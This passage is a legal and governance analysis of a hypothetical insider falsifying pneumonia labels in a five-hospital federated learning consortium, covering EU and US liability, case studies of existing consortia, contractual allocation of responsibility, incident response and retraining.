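The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules on training data, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

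| Rule | Duty that matters here | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Hospitals must keep patients' data accurate and secure | Applies |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers must manage risks and report serious incidents | Applies |
| AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Manufacturers must control training data and guard against poisoning | Starts in August 2028 for medical devices |
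| EU Product Liability Directive of 2024 | Manufacturers must pay for harm from defective software | Covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| European Health Data Space | Hospitals must describe their data and supply them for approved research | Starts in March 2029 for most kinds of data |
| HIPAA Security Rule | Hospitals must protect records from improper alteration | Applies |
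| Proposed revision of that rule | Stricter and more specific security measures | Final action projected for July 2027 |
| US law on internet-connected devices | Manufacturers must plan for security vulnerabilities | Applies |

A device already on sale in August 2028 will be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is unclear whether retraining the same network on data from new patients counts as a change of design. A consortium that retrains every year should probably assume that it might.

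The duties could also be reduced before they take effect. By August 2027 the European Commission must identify which of them it can limit because device law already gives equivalent protection. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) reports that machinery has been removed from the list of products that must meet the Act's requirements directly, while medical devices remain on it. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the device rules and change that list again. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), the proposal would make device law the primary framework.

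### The technician and hospital C

The technician has probably committed a crime. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish anyone who intentionally alters computer data "without right", at least in cases that are not minor, and a technician who is permitted to correct labels has no right to falsify them. The patient could also sue the technician, but the technician is unlikely to be able to pay for intensive care.

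Hospital C has duties under the GDPR whether or not anyone builds a product. It must take every reasonable step to correct inaccurate personal data, and its security measures must protect the integrity of the data as well as their secrecy. An unlawful alteration counts as a data breach even if nothing leaks. C must normally tell the data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The wording of this exemption seems to allow risks to patients at other hospitals to count. If they do, C cannot decide against reporting just because the technician changed only the training copy and C's own patients are safe.

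C cannot avoid liability under the GDPR merely by showing that the technician disobeyed instructions. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that defence in 2024, in a case against the German company juris, which had blamed someone acting under its authority. An employer's ordinary liability for its staff can be narrower. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court cleared the supermarket chain Morrisons of liability for an auditor who had leaked colleagues' payroll data, because the leak was part of a personal vendetta and not part of the job. The same reasoning seems to apply to a technician who sabotages labels out of spite.

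The patient at D would have difficulty claiming under the GDPR, because it protects people whose data an organisation handles, and the false labels describe C's patients. The GDPR gives "any person" harmed by an infringement a right to compensation, but most claimants have been people whose own data was mishandled. The patient would therefore probably rely on national negligence law and argue that C was negligent in letting one person change 250 labels without a second approval. C knew that other hospitals would use the model, so it would struggle to argue that harm to their patients was unforeseeable.

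From 2029 the European Health Data Space, an EU system for reusing health records in research, will also require hospitals, as data holders, to describe their datasets for a public catalogue and check the descriptions every year. Publicly funded datasets will need a quality label that covers accuracy. Hospitals will owe these duties to a national data access body, not to partner hospitals, and a dataset's description can be accurate even if some of its X-rays are mislabelled.

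Abtahi and colleagues worry that the system could spread poisoning across the continent. They calculate that three to five compromised countries would make up 11% to 19% of its 27 members. They assume that the countries will train models together by federated learning, but the regulation does not require that. Under the regulation, approved researchers normally work on the data inside a secure computing environment. It is still sensible to suggest, as they do, that the Commission write security requirements into the detailed rules due by March 2027.

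### The coordinating centre and the question of who is the provider

The coordinating centre may share responsibility under the GDPR even though it never sees an X-ray. Organisations that jointly decide why and how to process personal data are joint controllers, and the Court of Justice held in 2018 that a joint controller does not need access to the data. The five hospitals and the centre are probably joint controllers for the training itself. If so, they must agree who does what, and each one responsible for the same damage can be liable for all of it and can then recover the others' shares from them.

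This shared responsibility covers only the operations they decide on together. If the technician falsified a label that C's staff had created for the project, the centre may share responsibility. If the false entry was already in C's clinical archive, C alone is probably responsible for it.

The AI Act puts most duties on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which defines the provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then markets it or puts it into service under their own name. Here the provider is the company. Supplying records or updates does not make a hospital a provider. If there were no company and the centre gave the model to the five hospitals under its own name for use on patients, the centre would be the provider, even if it charged nothing. If each hospital put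 its own name on its copy, there could be five providers. The Act has no equivalent of joint controllers for bodies that build a model together.

Hospital D could also become the provider of its own version of the device. It would take over the company's duties for that version if it retrained the device on local patients in a way that the original assessment did not foresee and that affected the device's compliance.

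EU device law relaxes its requirements for devices that a hospital makes for its own use, but only if the hospital does not transfer them to another legal entity. Five separate hospitals sharing one model would have trouble meeting that condition, even if they kept the model within their consortium.

### Duties that begin with a product

Nobody had a duty under the AI Act to prevent the technician from changing the labels, and the same would be true if it happened after August 2028. The Act does not apply to research and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, except for testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts systems built and used solely for research.

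Once the company decides to sell the model, the Act's requirements apply to the training the hospitals have already done. Article 10 requires suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning the data, which must be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The company has to show compliance for records it has never seen, perhaps years after the annotators have left. If hospital C did not keep the original labels, the company cannot recover them.

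The Act partly helps the company by requiring a written agreement between the provider and anyone who supplies a model, component, service or process for the system. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments made breaches punishable by fines. The centre supplies the model, so it needs such an agreement with the company. But the Act's list of supplied items does not include data, and hospital C supplies its update to the centre, not to the company. C's lawyers could argue that the duty does not extend to C. Unless the hospitals have already promised each other access, the company may be unable to find out how C labelled its X-rays.

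An independent assessor, called a notified body, may also ask for full access to the training data, remotely if necessary. This is difficult for a federation, which is designed so that nobody sees everyone's records. The Act's preamble allows outside specialists to verify a dataset's integrity, so one solution would be for an inspector to visit each hospital and report to the assessor. If the data do not meet the standard, the provider must retrain the model before applying again.

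### The manufacturer and the AI Act's rule on poisoning

Article 15(5) of the AI Act requires technical solutions that include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance, and to make sure that it meets the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15. Abtahi and colleagues are therefore only partly right to say that the AI Act and the Medical Device Regulation lack specific requirements for adversarial testing (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses).

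A manufacturer that never considered poisoning would therefore struggle to show that it complied. But the Act does not specify which attack to simulate, how many false records to try or what counts as a pass. It expressly requires adversarial testing for the most powerful general-purpose models, but not for medical devices. The criticism is fair for the Medical Device Regulation, which requires risk management and information security in line with the state of the art but has no rule on training data. Abtahi and colleagues cite a European Parliament page dated 2023 for the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

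Article 15(5) is also an imperfect fit for insiders. Its general duty is to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, but the technician at C had a valid account. The sentence on data poisoning has no such limit, so it is better read as covering insiders too. The Act defines model poisoning more narrowly than security researchers do, as tampering with pre-trained components, whereas an engineer in a federation would alter an update during training. A regulator could still treat that as an attack on the system's performance, but only by relying on the general wording.

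Until August 2028, the company's main duties to regulators come from device law. It must monitor the device, report the patient's case to the authorities and correct or withdraw the product. It must also have enough money or insurance to cover potential claims.

### What the manufacturer owes the patient

The 2024 Product Liability Directive is the patient's best route to compensation if the company launches the device in, say, January 2027. The directive expressly treats software as a product. The patient has to prove that the device was defective, that they suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. The company cannot reduce what it owes by showing that a third party, such as the technician, contributed to the damage.

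The company could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect. This defence depends on the general state of scientific and technical knowledge, not on what one company could see. Relabelling a random sample is a well-known method, and a check of 300 of hospital C's 2,000 records would almost certainly have included some of the 250 false labels. The defence might work better if the defect were a subtle backdoor.

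Other parties may be liable as makers of a defective component. The centre could plausibly be one of them if it licensed the model commercially. Hospital C's position is harder to predict because its update is a list of numbers that is averaged with other updates, and the directive's preamble excludes mere information from the meaning of "product". A court might treat C as a supplier of data and decide its liability under negligence law instead.

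### What hospital D owes its patient

Hospital D is the most obvious defendant because it treated the patient. In most countries the patient would have to show that D or its doctor fell below the expected standard of care, for example by trusting the device when a fever and a bad cough pointed to pneumonia. A doctor who reasonably relied on an approved device might not be at fault.

Some national laws go further. In 2011 the Court of Justice allowed France to keep a rule that makes public hospitals liable for defective equipment even when the hospitals are not at fault. The case concerned a 13-year-old boy burned during surgery by a faulty heated mattress. Under such a rule, D might have to compensate the patient and then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

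From August 2028 D will also have duties as a deployer, the AI Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. It will have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the device, stop using it if it seems to present a risk, and report a serious incident immediately. It will have to keep the automatic logs it controls for a period that suits the device's purpose, normally at least six months. If D kept them for only six months, it could delete the record of how the device read this patient's X-ray before anyone suspected the labels at C.

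### The same case in the United States

The HIPAA Security Rule requires American hospitals to protect electronic patient information from improper alteration and to consider a mechanism to confirm that nobody has altered it without authorization. If the technician changed labels in identifiable records, hospital C may have to answer to the Office for Civil Rights. If C had properly removed the identifying details before labelling, the rule would not cover the training copy, so a consortium that follows good privacy practice may lose the protection of the one federal rule that covers the integrity of its training data.

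The HIPAA Security Rule dates from 2003. The government proposed a major revision in January 2025, which drew nearly 5,000 comments, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the health department has moved the revision from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions". The existing rule remains fully enforceable in the meantime, according to Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027*. The EHR Association, which represents companies that make hospital record systems, objects in *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) that the proposal would make hospitals follow "authoritative sources" on matters such as encryption without naming any.

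Abtahi and colleagues, who cite Food and Drug Administration (FDA) documents from 2017 to 2023, say that the agency's guidance on medical devices focuses more on gradual loss of performance than on attacks. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that lists data poisoning among the threats a manufacturer should address. Its separate cybersecurity guidance recommends penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the device. Guidance does not bind manufacturers, but a federal statute requires makers of internet-connected medical devices to submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. American manufacturers therefore have more reason to consider attacks than Abtahi and colleagues suggest, though no rule requires a device to pass a specific test for poisoning.

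The patient cannot sue under HIPAA, which leaves state law. There are three main routes:

- A malpractice claim against hospital D or its doctor requires proof of substandard care.
- A product liability claim against the manufacturer depends partly on whether the state treats software as a product. Federal law blocks most such claims for devices with full premarket approval, but usually not for those cleared because they resemble an existing device, as most AI imaging tools are.
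- A negligence claim against hospital C or the centre requires a duty of care towards a stranger at another hospital. C could also argue that sabotage was outside the technician's job, so the patient would do better to attack C's own supervision and access controls.

### Proving that the false labels caused the harm

In all these claims, the claimant has to show that the false labels at C caused the missed pneumonia at D. Suppose the model would have missed 10% of pneumonia cases without the false labels and now misses 15%. Of every 15 patients it misses, 10 would have been missed anyway, so the chance that the false labels caused a particular patient's missed diagnosis is 5/15, or 33%. That is too low for an American court that asks whether causation is more likely than not. Statistics alone could prove causation only if the labels more than doubled the miss rate.

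| Effect of the false labels | Missed without them | Missed with them | Chance they caused a given miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight harm to everyone | 10% | 15% | 33% |
| Miss rate doubled | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| One group of patients targeted | 10% | 50% | 80% |

A saboteur who does a little harm to everybody is harder to hold liable than one who targets a single group, even if the first injures more people. The patient must also show that earlier treatment would have kept them out of intensive care.

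Retraining the model with the correct labels and testing it on the same X-ray would give better evidence. Training involves chance, so an expert would need to train several models with each set of labels. If 18 of 20 models trained on the correct labels detected the pneumonia and only two of 20 trained on the false labels did, few courts would attribute the error to chance. But this test requires the frozen datasets, the original settings and the help of all five hospitals, which may be hard to get if they are suing one another by then.

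The EU directive makes the patient's case easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presumes that the device was defective if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that the device was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. The patient does not have to identify hospital C. But the disclosure rule covers only evidence the defendant has. Hospital C has the labels, and a centre that used secure aggregation never had C's individual update.

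The manufacturer must then find the source of the false data when it tries to recover its money, and none of the presumptions is designed to help it. Courts have rules for cases where one of several parties must have caused an injury. In *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California case, two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and one pellet hit a third man's eye. The court made both liable unless they could show whose shot it was. German law has a similar rule. Both rules assume that every defendant did something wrong, but four of the five hospitals here did not. The rules would help the manufacturer only if all five had neglected the same precaution, such as checking labels, and perhaps not even then, because a hospital that checked carelessly but supplied true labels has harmed nobody.

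Even if the evidence points to hospital C and to the technician's account, the technician could claim that somebody had stolen the password. That claim might keep the technician out of prison, but it would protect the hospital less, because it would still have to explain why it failed to control its accounts.

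## How a consortium can divide responsibility for data integrity

Hospital C's position would be clearer if the five hospitals had agreed before training who would control accounts and who would check labels. Such an agreement can make someone responsible for preventing harm to patients, while the law mostly decides who pays after harm has occurred. Bottomly and colleagues list the lack of shared accountability between partner institutions among the main gaps academic medical centres face in federated learning. Existing consortia have mostly relied on trust in place of shared accountability.

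### What four consortia did

*Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection* (Pati, Baid and colleagues, 2022) describes a model trained to outline glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, on MRI scans from 6,314 patients. The project, Federated Tumor Segmentation (FeTS), was the largest of its kind at the time, with data from 71 sites on six continents. Forty-nine sites trained the model together, six kept their scans for testing it, and the scans from the other 16 came from a public collection.

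A site could join FeTS if it had suitable scans and its ethics board approved. The organisers let each site's security team read the source code, and the sites' security officers interviewed the organisers. These steps did more to protect the sites from the software than to protect the consortium from the sites. To keep labels consistent, the organisers wrote an illustrated guide that included common mistakes, supplied shared software for preparing scans and held training sessions. Specialists at each site then corrected outlines drafted by existing models. In a later survey, 96% of the sites called the written guidance essential.

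Each site set aside a fifth of its cases and tested the shared model on them in every round. The organisers reviewed the scores manually. Some labelling errors lowered the overall score enough for the organisers to find and correct them during training. They found subtler errors only after training, when they looked for sites with unusually low scores. One was Site 48, where the model seemed to learn nothing from the local data. The site shared a small sample of its scans, which contained wrongly drawn outlines.

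Pati and colleagues think Site 48 did no visible harm because it had only 46 cases, less than 1% of the total. They do not know how much better the model would have been without the site's errors. The method also depends on errors being common at a site. In a yes-or-no task such as detecting pneumonia, false labels on 1% of a hospital's test cases would lower its score by at most one percentage point, and someone reading the scores by hand would probably miss that.

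The FeTS paper names poisoned updates as a threat, but the project relied on "a collaborative network of trusted sites" whose staff confirmed one another's identity through personal contact. The coordinating server ran on protected hardware, which gave the sites some assurance that it combined their updates correctly. However, the server used plain averaging, weighted by the amount of data at each site, so it had no similar protection against a bad update from a site.

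EXAM, a project from the first year of the pandemic, predicted how much oxygen COVID-19 patients would need from their vital signs, laboratory results and chest X-rays. According to *Federated Learning used for predicting outcomes in SARS-COV-2 patients* (2021), 20 institutions trained the model without first making their data uniform. It scored over 0.92 out of 1 on average at distinguishing patients with different oxygen needs, 16% better than models trained at single sites. Pati and colleagues point out that EXAM's labels were entries in medical records, while FeTS needed experts to draw outlines. EXAM's labels are probably easier to check, because a patient's oxygen treatment usually appears in several parts of the record. The high score is weaker evidence that nobody tampered with the data, since a model with a backdoor could have scored just as well.

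Four American cancer centres founded the Cancer AI Alliance in 2024. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Joins Cancer AI Alliance* (2024) lists one of them, Fred Hutch in Seattle, as the coordinating centre. A committee of cancer-centre representatives was to set the criteria for new members, according to the founding press release, carried by OncLive. The platform opened in 2025 with records from over a million patients. Dana-Farber, another founder, announced "a unified technical, legal and governance structure" at the time but gave no details.

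Fred Hutch (2026) describes eight pilot projects. In one, a researcher develops a model on Fred Hutch's data before sending it to the other centres. Each centre trains it on about 70% of its de-identified records and tests it on the rest, under protocols approved by an ethics board. In another pilot, AI agents turn a doctor's question into code, run it and interpret the result. The agents record every step in a notebook, and two researchers check the analyses by repeating them themselves. Neither Dana-Farber's announcement nor Fred Hutch's mentions faulty labels or malicious partners, but announcements rarely cover such matters, so the alliance may well have unpublicised rules.

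*Implementing a Nordic-Baltic Federated Health Data Network* (Chomutare, Babic and colleagues, 2024) describes the FederatedHealth project, which has six sites, only two of which are hospitals, in five countries. Each partner must obtain the permits its country requires, and all partners are joint controllers of the network under data protection law. The code of conduct makes participants "responsible for the accuracy and quality of the data they provide", and a separate consortium agreement sets out how to settle disputes. The code does not specify who verifies the data or what happens to a partner that supplies false data.

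FederatedHealth considers malicious participants in an appendix on the defences available in NVIDIA FLARE. The appendix lists robust aggregation and activity logs, and notes that FLARE's documentation does not recommend any quality control for training data. It also claims that privacy noise and encryption help to identify abnormal updates, which seems wrong, because both normally hide the differences that the centre needs to see. The project had not yet tested any of these defences on false hospital data, and its 2024 experiments used public medical text instead of patients' records.

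### Making the hospital guarantee its data

The FederatedHealth code makes each hospital responsible for the data it contributes, and there is a strong reason to do so. Only hospital C can open its X-rays, ask an annotator about a label, or compare the label with the rest of the patient's record. It also employs the people who could falsify the data, so only it can restrict their accounts or discipline them.

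A contract can assign responsibility for data integrity through a warranty or an indemnity. A warranty is a promise that something is true, such as that the labels are accurate. An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses. With both, hospital C would have to pay for the harm its false labels caused at other hospitals, which would give its managers a reason to prevent it.

Every large set of labels contains honest mistakes, so an unconditional warranty of accuracy would be untrue. C could instead promise that it had followed certain procedures and reported the results. For example, it might declare that a second clinician had relabelled 300 randomly chosen X-rays and disagreed with 12 of the labels. The partners could then decide whether that rate, 4%, was acceptable, and C would be in breach if it had invented the check.

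An indemnity is hardest on small hospitals. Suppose false labels from hospital E lead to €8 million in compensation, retraining and product recalls, and E has a yearly surplus of €400,000. An unlimited indemnity would cost E 20 years of surplus, so E could not keep its promise to the partners. E's lawyers would probably advise against signing it, and without E the consortium would lose its children's X-rays. Insurance might cover careless mistakes, but many policies exclude deliberate acts, so the partners should find out whether E's policy covers sabotage by an employee.

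Sharing the loss does not fully solve this. If the five hospitals split €8 million in proportion to their records, E's 5% share would still be €400,000, a year's surplus, even when somebody else was at fault. A cap is more realistic. Each hospital could pay the first €50,000 of any loss traced to its data, and another party would have to cover the rest. That amount is enough to make managers take notice without bankrupting any hospital.

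### Making the coordinating centre check

Only the centre can compare the hospitals with one another. Site 48's staff had presumably thought their outlines were acceptable, and the problem became visible only when the organisers compared the site's scores with everyone else's. So it seems reasonable to blame the centre if it misses an obvious warning.

The centre cannot open the records to find out why a hospital looks unusual, so it should be responsible for carrying out the agreed comparisons but not for whether the labels are correct.

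The centre's incentives are mixed too. It wants a finished model and willing partners, and it could lose both by accusing a hospital. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, suggest halting aggregation automatically when performance gaps between sites or patient groups exceed limits set in advance. This would spare the centre's staff an awkward decision, but the partners would still have to choose limits that do not stop training whenever a specialist hospital's results look different.

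A coordinating centre may also contribute its own data to the model. Fred Hutch, for example, coordinates the Cancer AI Alliance, contributes patients' records and leads two of the eight pilots. Bottomly and colleagues propose that the partner with the most mature AI governance lead the evaluation for everyone, which would save smaller hospitals a lot of work. But that partner may also have the most data, and in Malkani's experiments on skin images, the largest contributor could do great damage. Another partner should therefore check the coordinating centre's data and updates.

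Funding varies widely between consortia. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK and the Cancer AI Alliance (CAIA)* reports $40 million in funding for the alliance, with support from seven technology companies. Chomutare and colleagues describe FederatedHealth's resources as "not nearly enough". A grant-funded centre of that kind could perhaps afford regular comparisons but not an €8 million claim.

### Making the manufacturer answer for the result

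It makes sense for a manufacturer that sells the model to cover losses above the hospitals' cap. The manufacturer earns money from the model, can add the cost of insurance to the price, and can refuse to release a version it does not trust. It also deals directly with the hospitals that use the device. Under the new European rules, it is already the patient's best route to compensation because its name is on the product.

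The manufacturer, however, knows the least about the data. It may have joined after training ended and never seen a model update or an X-ray. It can refuse a release only on evidence from the hospitals and the centre. The licence should therefore entitle it to the results of each hospital's label checks, the history of dataset versions and a visit by an independent inspector. Without those rights, it would be insuring a risk it could not measure, and would probably charge for that or withdraw.

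If the manufacturer paid for everything, the hospitals would have less reason to check their labels. The €50,000 that each hospital pays first is meant to prevent this. A small start-up might also fail after one large claim, so the hospitals should ask for proof of insurance before they license the model.

Some models have no manufacturer. Pati and colleagues, for example, released theirs to the public with the source code. Without a manufacturer, a committee of partner hospitals would have to decide whether a model was fit for release. The committee should be more cautious because it would have no sales income to pay for mistakes and cannot recall copies that strangers have downloaded.

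### Who does each task, who checks it and who pays

The contributing hospital has the best access to the facts, the centre has the best view across sites, and the manufacturer usually has the most money. A workable agreement divides the tasks among them and has someone else check each one. The table below draws on the arguments above and on the 2026 guidance from Ellrott and colleagues and from Bottomly and colleagues, though neither source proposes this exact division.

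| Task | Who does it | Who checks it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label quality | The hospital's clinicians | A clinician outside the labelling team, using a random sample that the centre picks by record number | All partners, in proportion to records |
| Account management | Each hospital's IT department, and the centre's for its own staff | The hospital's security chief; a partner hospital reviews the centre's administrators | Each institution |
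| Dataset registration | The hospital's data engineer | The centre, which compares the registered hash with the one used in training | The hospital for storage, the centre for the register |
| Update review | The centre | A partner hospital, in rotation, with power to halt a round | The consortium's common budget |
| Release approval | The manufacturer, or a committee of partners if there is none | Each hospital, on its own patients, and an independent assessor where the law requires one | The manufacturer, or the common budget |

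The partners should share the cost of label checks because small hospitals otherwise pay far more per record. For their samples to have the same chance of including a false label, hospital A has to relabel about 300 X-rays and hospital E about 240. At two minutes per X-ray, that takes A ten hours and E eight, though A has eight times as many records. The five hospitals together need about 46 hours. If they split the cost by number of records, A would pay for between 18 and 19 of those hours and E for a little over two. A also benefits from the checks at E, because false labels there would damage the model both hospitals use.

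The consortium also needs a rule for computing costs. Ellrott and colleagues warn that a hospital pays for whatever computation its partners run on its machines, so a careless or hostile partner could run up a large bill. The agreement can limit each partner's use or bill whoever submitted the job.

Some hospitals will struggle to find a second person for every task. Chomutare and colleagues want someone at each site to understand all the code that runs there, but the expertise was not always available. AI agents that write new analysis code within minutes will make it harder to understand all the code. A hospital with one engineer could ask a larger partner to review code and accounts, as long as the partner cannot change them.

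Bottomly and colleagues, two of whom work for NVIDIA, decide how much review a project needs by rating its data and its model as high or low risk. A project rated low on both gets an expedited review. In their example, several medical centres use de-identified records to train a simple model for research. An expedited review may be enough to protect privacy there, but de-identifying records does not make their labels more accurate. If a company might later license the model for use on patients, the partners should review the training data as strictly as if the model were already licensed for that use.

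For high-risk projects, Bottomly and colleagues want reviewers to certify a model before federated training and assess it again afterwards. The first review includes deliberate attacks in a simulation, which they describe as the hardest part. The second review is a natural point for the manufacturer or the committee to refuse release.

Software also has to enforce the agreement. De Wit, Gleadall and colleagues (2026) argue that most federated learning frameworks are still proofs of concept, with too little control over who takes part, what they may do and what record they leave. Their platform, FLA³, applies these controls during training. Even a well-funded network can start training models before its rules are finished. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) had trained and tested models in a pilot with two hospitals, yet NCI's *Federated Learning* (2026) describes its bylaws as still in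 progress.

### A suspected incident at hospital C

Ellrott and colleagues recommend a written plan for responding to poisoning that states when to return to an earlier model and when to remove a site's influence. Suppose the company's device is already in use when a routine test at hospital B finds that the shared model misses 25% of pneumonia cases in women under 40, up from 10%. Hospitals A and D get similar results. When the centre tests each hospital's local model on other hospitals' patients, hospital C's performs worst for women under 40.

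The centre should preserve evidence before it suspends C, because a suspension would warn anyone there who had something to hide. It copies the saved models, the updates and the register of dataset hashes, then calls C's security chief instead of the radiology department. C's security staff copy the training data, the original labels and the access logs to storage that the people under investigation cannot reach. The centre and C should finish these steps within hours.

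The centre then suspends C and stops counting its updates. To prevent suspension from being misused against a rival, the agreement could require the consent of one uninvolved hospital and a review within two weeks. It should also state that suspension is not a finding of guilt. A new scanner or a misunderstood labelling guide is a more likely cause than sabotage, and C will cooperate more readily if nobody has accused it.

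Users need a warning even before anyone knows the cause. The company tells hospitals to stop relying on the device for women under 40, and doctors reread X-rays of these women that the device recently classified as normal. The company should pay for the rereading, at least at first, because an argument over the bill would delay it. The legal deadlines for reporting a data breach or a device incident may already be running.

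Meanwhile, C compares the versions of its dataset. Suppose the register shows a new version after round 600 of 1,000, with 250 labels changed from "pneumonia" to "normal", all logged under one technician's account. A clinician from another hospital visits C and rereads those X-rays without seeing either label. If the clinician finds pneumonia in nearly all of them, the consortium knows that the new labels are false and can repair the model before establishing who was using the account.

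The partners still have to confirm that these labels caused the fault. They can train several test models under each of three conditions. The results might look like this:

| Training run | Pneumonia missed in women under 40 |
|---|---|
| All five hospitals, data as used | 25% |
| Without hospital C | 11% |
| All five, with C's original labels restored | 10% |

These hypothetical results would suggest that the problem was in the labels. If the last run still missed 25%, the investigators would instead look for altered images or a tampered update at C.

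### Removing a hospital's influence from the model

The centre cannot remove C's influence by just subtracting C's past updates from the finished model, because the other hospitals calculated their own updates on a model that C had already changed.

In a simple example, the model has a single parameter that starts at 0. Data from four honest hospitals pull it towards 1, and hospital C's false data pull it towards −1. In each round, every hospital's update moves the parameter half the distance to that hospital's target, and the centre averages the five updates with equal weight.

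| | Average honest update | C's update | Parameter afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0.30 |
| Round 2 | +0.35 | −0.65 | 0.45 |

C's share of the two rounds was −0.10 and −0.13, so subtracting it gives 0.68. Averaging only the four honest hospitals' recorded updates gives 0.50 + 0.35 = 0.85. But if C had never taken part, the parameter would have reached 0.50 and then 0.75. Both shortcuts give the wrong value because C's first update influenced the honest hospitals' second one.

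The dependable method is to restore a model saved before the false data entered and retrain it from there. In this case the centre would restore the model from round 600 and repeat 400 rounds. If the labels had been false from the beginning, it would have to repeat all 1,000. Saving every version takes little storage. A model with eight million parameters takes up about 32 megabytes at four bytes per parameter, so a thousand versions would need about 32 gigabytes. Retraining also requires the other hospitals to have kept the versions of their datasets that they used at the time.

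Researchers are developing faster methods, known as federated unlearning, that try to remove a participant's influence without full retraining. Ellrott and colleagues advise consortia to choose a method in advance and test restoring an earlier version of the model. A consortium that uses a faster method should compare the result with a fully retrained model at least once, because an approximate method could leave part of a backdoor in place.

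Retraining without C also discards its 1,750 correctly labelled records, about a sixth of the consortium's total. If C can restore the original labels and show that the rest of its data are sound, the partners should probably retrain with the corrected data. In the meantime, they could use the model trained without C, provided it passes the same tests as any other release.

### Readmission

C should return when the partners have reason to trust its data again, whether or not a court has dealt with the technician. They could require C to close shared accounts, introduce two-person approval for label changes and let an outside clinician relabel a random sample. For the first 50 rounds after C returns, the centre could cut C's weight from 20% to 10% and train a second model without C for comparison. If C's managers had known about the false labels and concealed them, tighter access controls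 would not be enough, and the partners might reasonably exclude the hospital permanently.

C might decide to leave instead. Ellrott and colleagues ask which rights and obligations survive a site's departure. For data integrity, the most important obligation is to keep the evidence. The agreement should require a departing hospital to preserve its logs and dataset versions for as long as anyone uses a model trained on its data, and to keep answering questions about those records.

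### Penalties and protected reporting

A large fine meant to deter hospitals from supplying false data can also discourage them from reporting it. Suppose the agreement fines a hospital €200,000 for supplying false data, or €500,000 if it knew and hid it. A hospital discovers false labels in its data that nobody else has noticed, and estimates a 20% chance that its partners will find out. Hiding the labels would cost it €100,000 on average (20% of €500,000), while reporting them would cost €200,000. A hospital that cared only about money would hide them unless the fine for concealment exceeded €1 million, which Hospital E could not pay.

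If the consortium waives the fine for prompt reports and correcting the labels costs €50,000, reporting becomes the cheaper choice. These figures are invented, and a hospital would also worry about its reputation and its patients. The waiver should cover honest mistakes and sabotage that the hospital's managers did not know about, but not a hospital that reports only after the centre has started asking questions. A consortium depends heavily on hospitals to report their own faults because the chance of detection is low in a federation.

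Staff need protection as well. Walter DeNino was a technician when he reported his superior, Eric Poehlman, and someone in that position has a lot to lose. The agreement can forbid hospitals to punish an employee who raises a concern in good faith, even if the concern is mistaken. It can also protect an annotator who admits mislabelling a batch of X-rays while tired. It should not protect anyone who falsified records, although a disciplinary panel could treat an early confession more leniently.

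Reports should go to someone who works for neither the hospital concerned nor the coordinating centre, since either could be the source of the problem. In a small consortium this could be a named clinician at another partner hospital, with a deputy elsewhere in case a report is about the clinician's own hospital.
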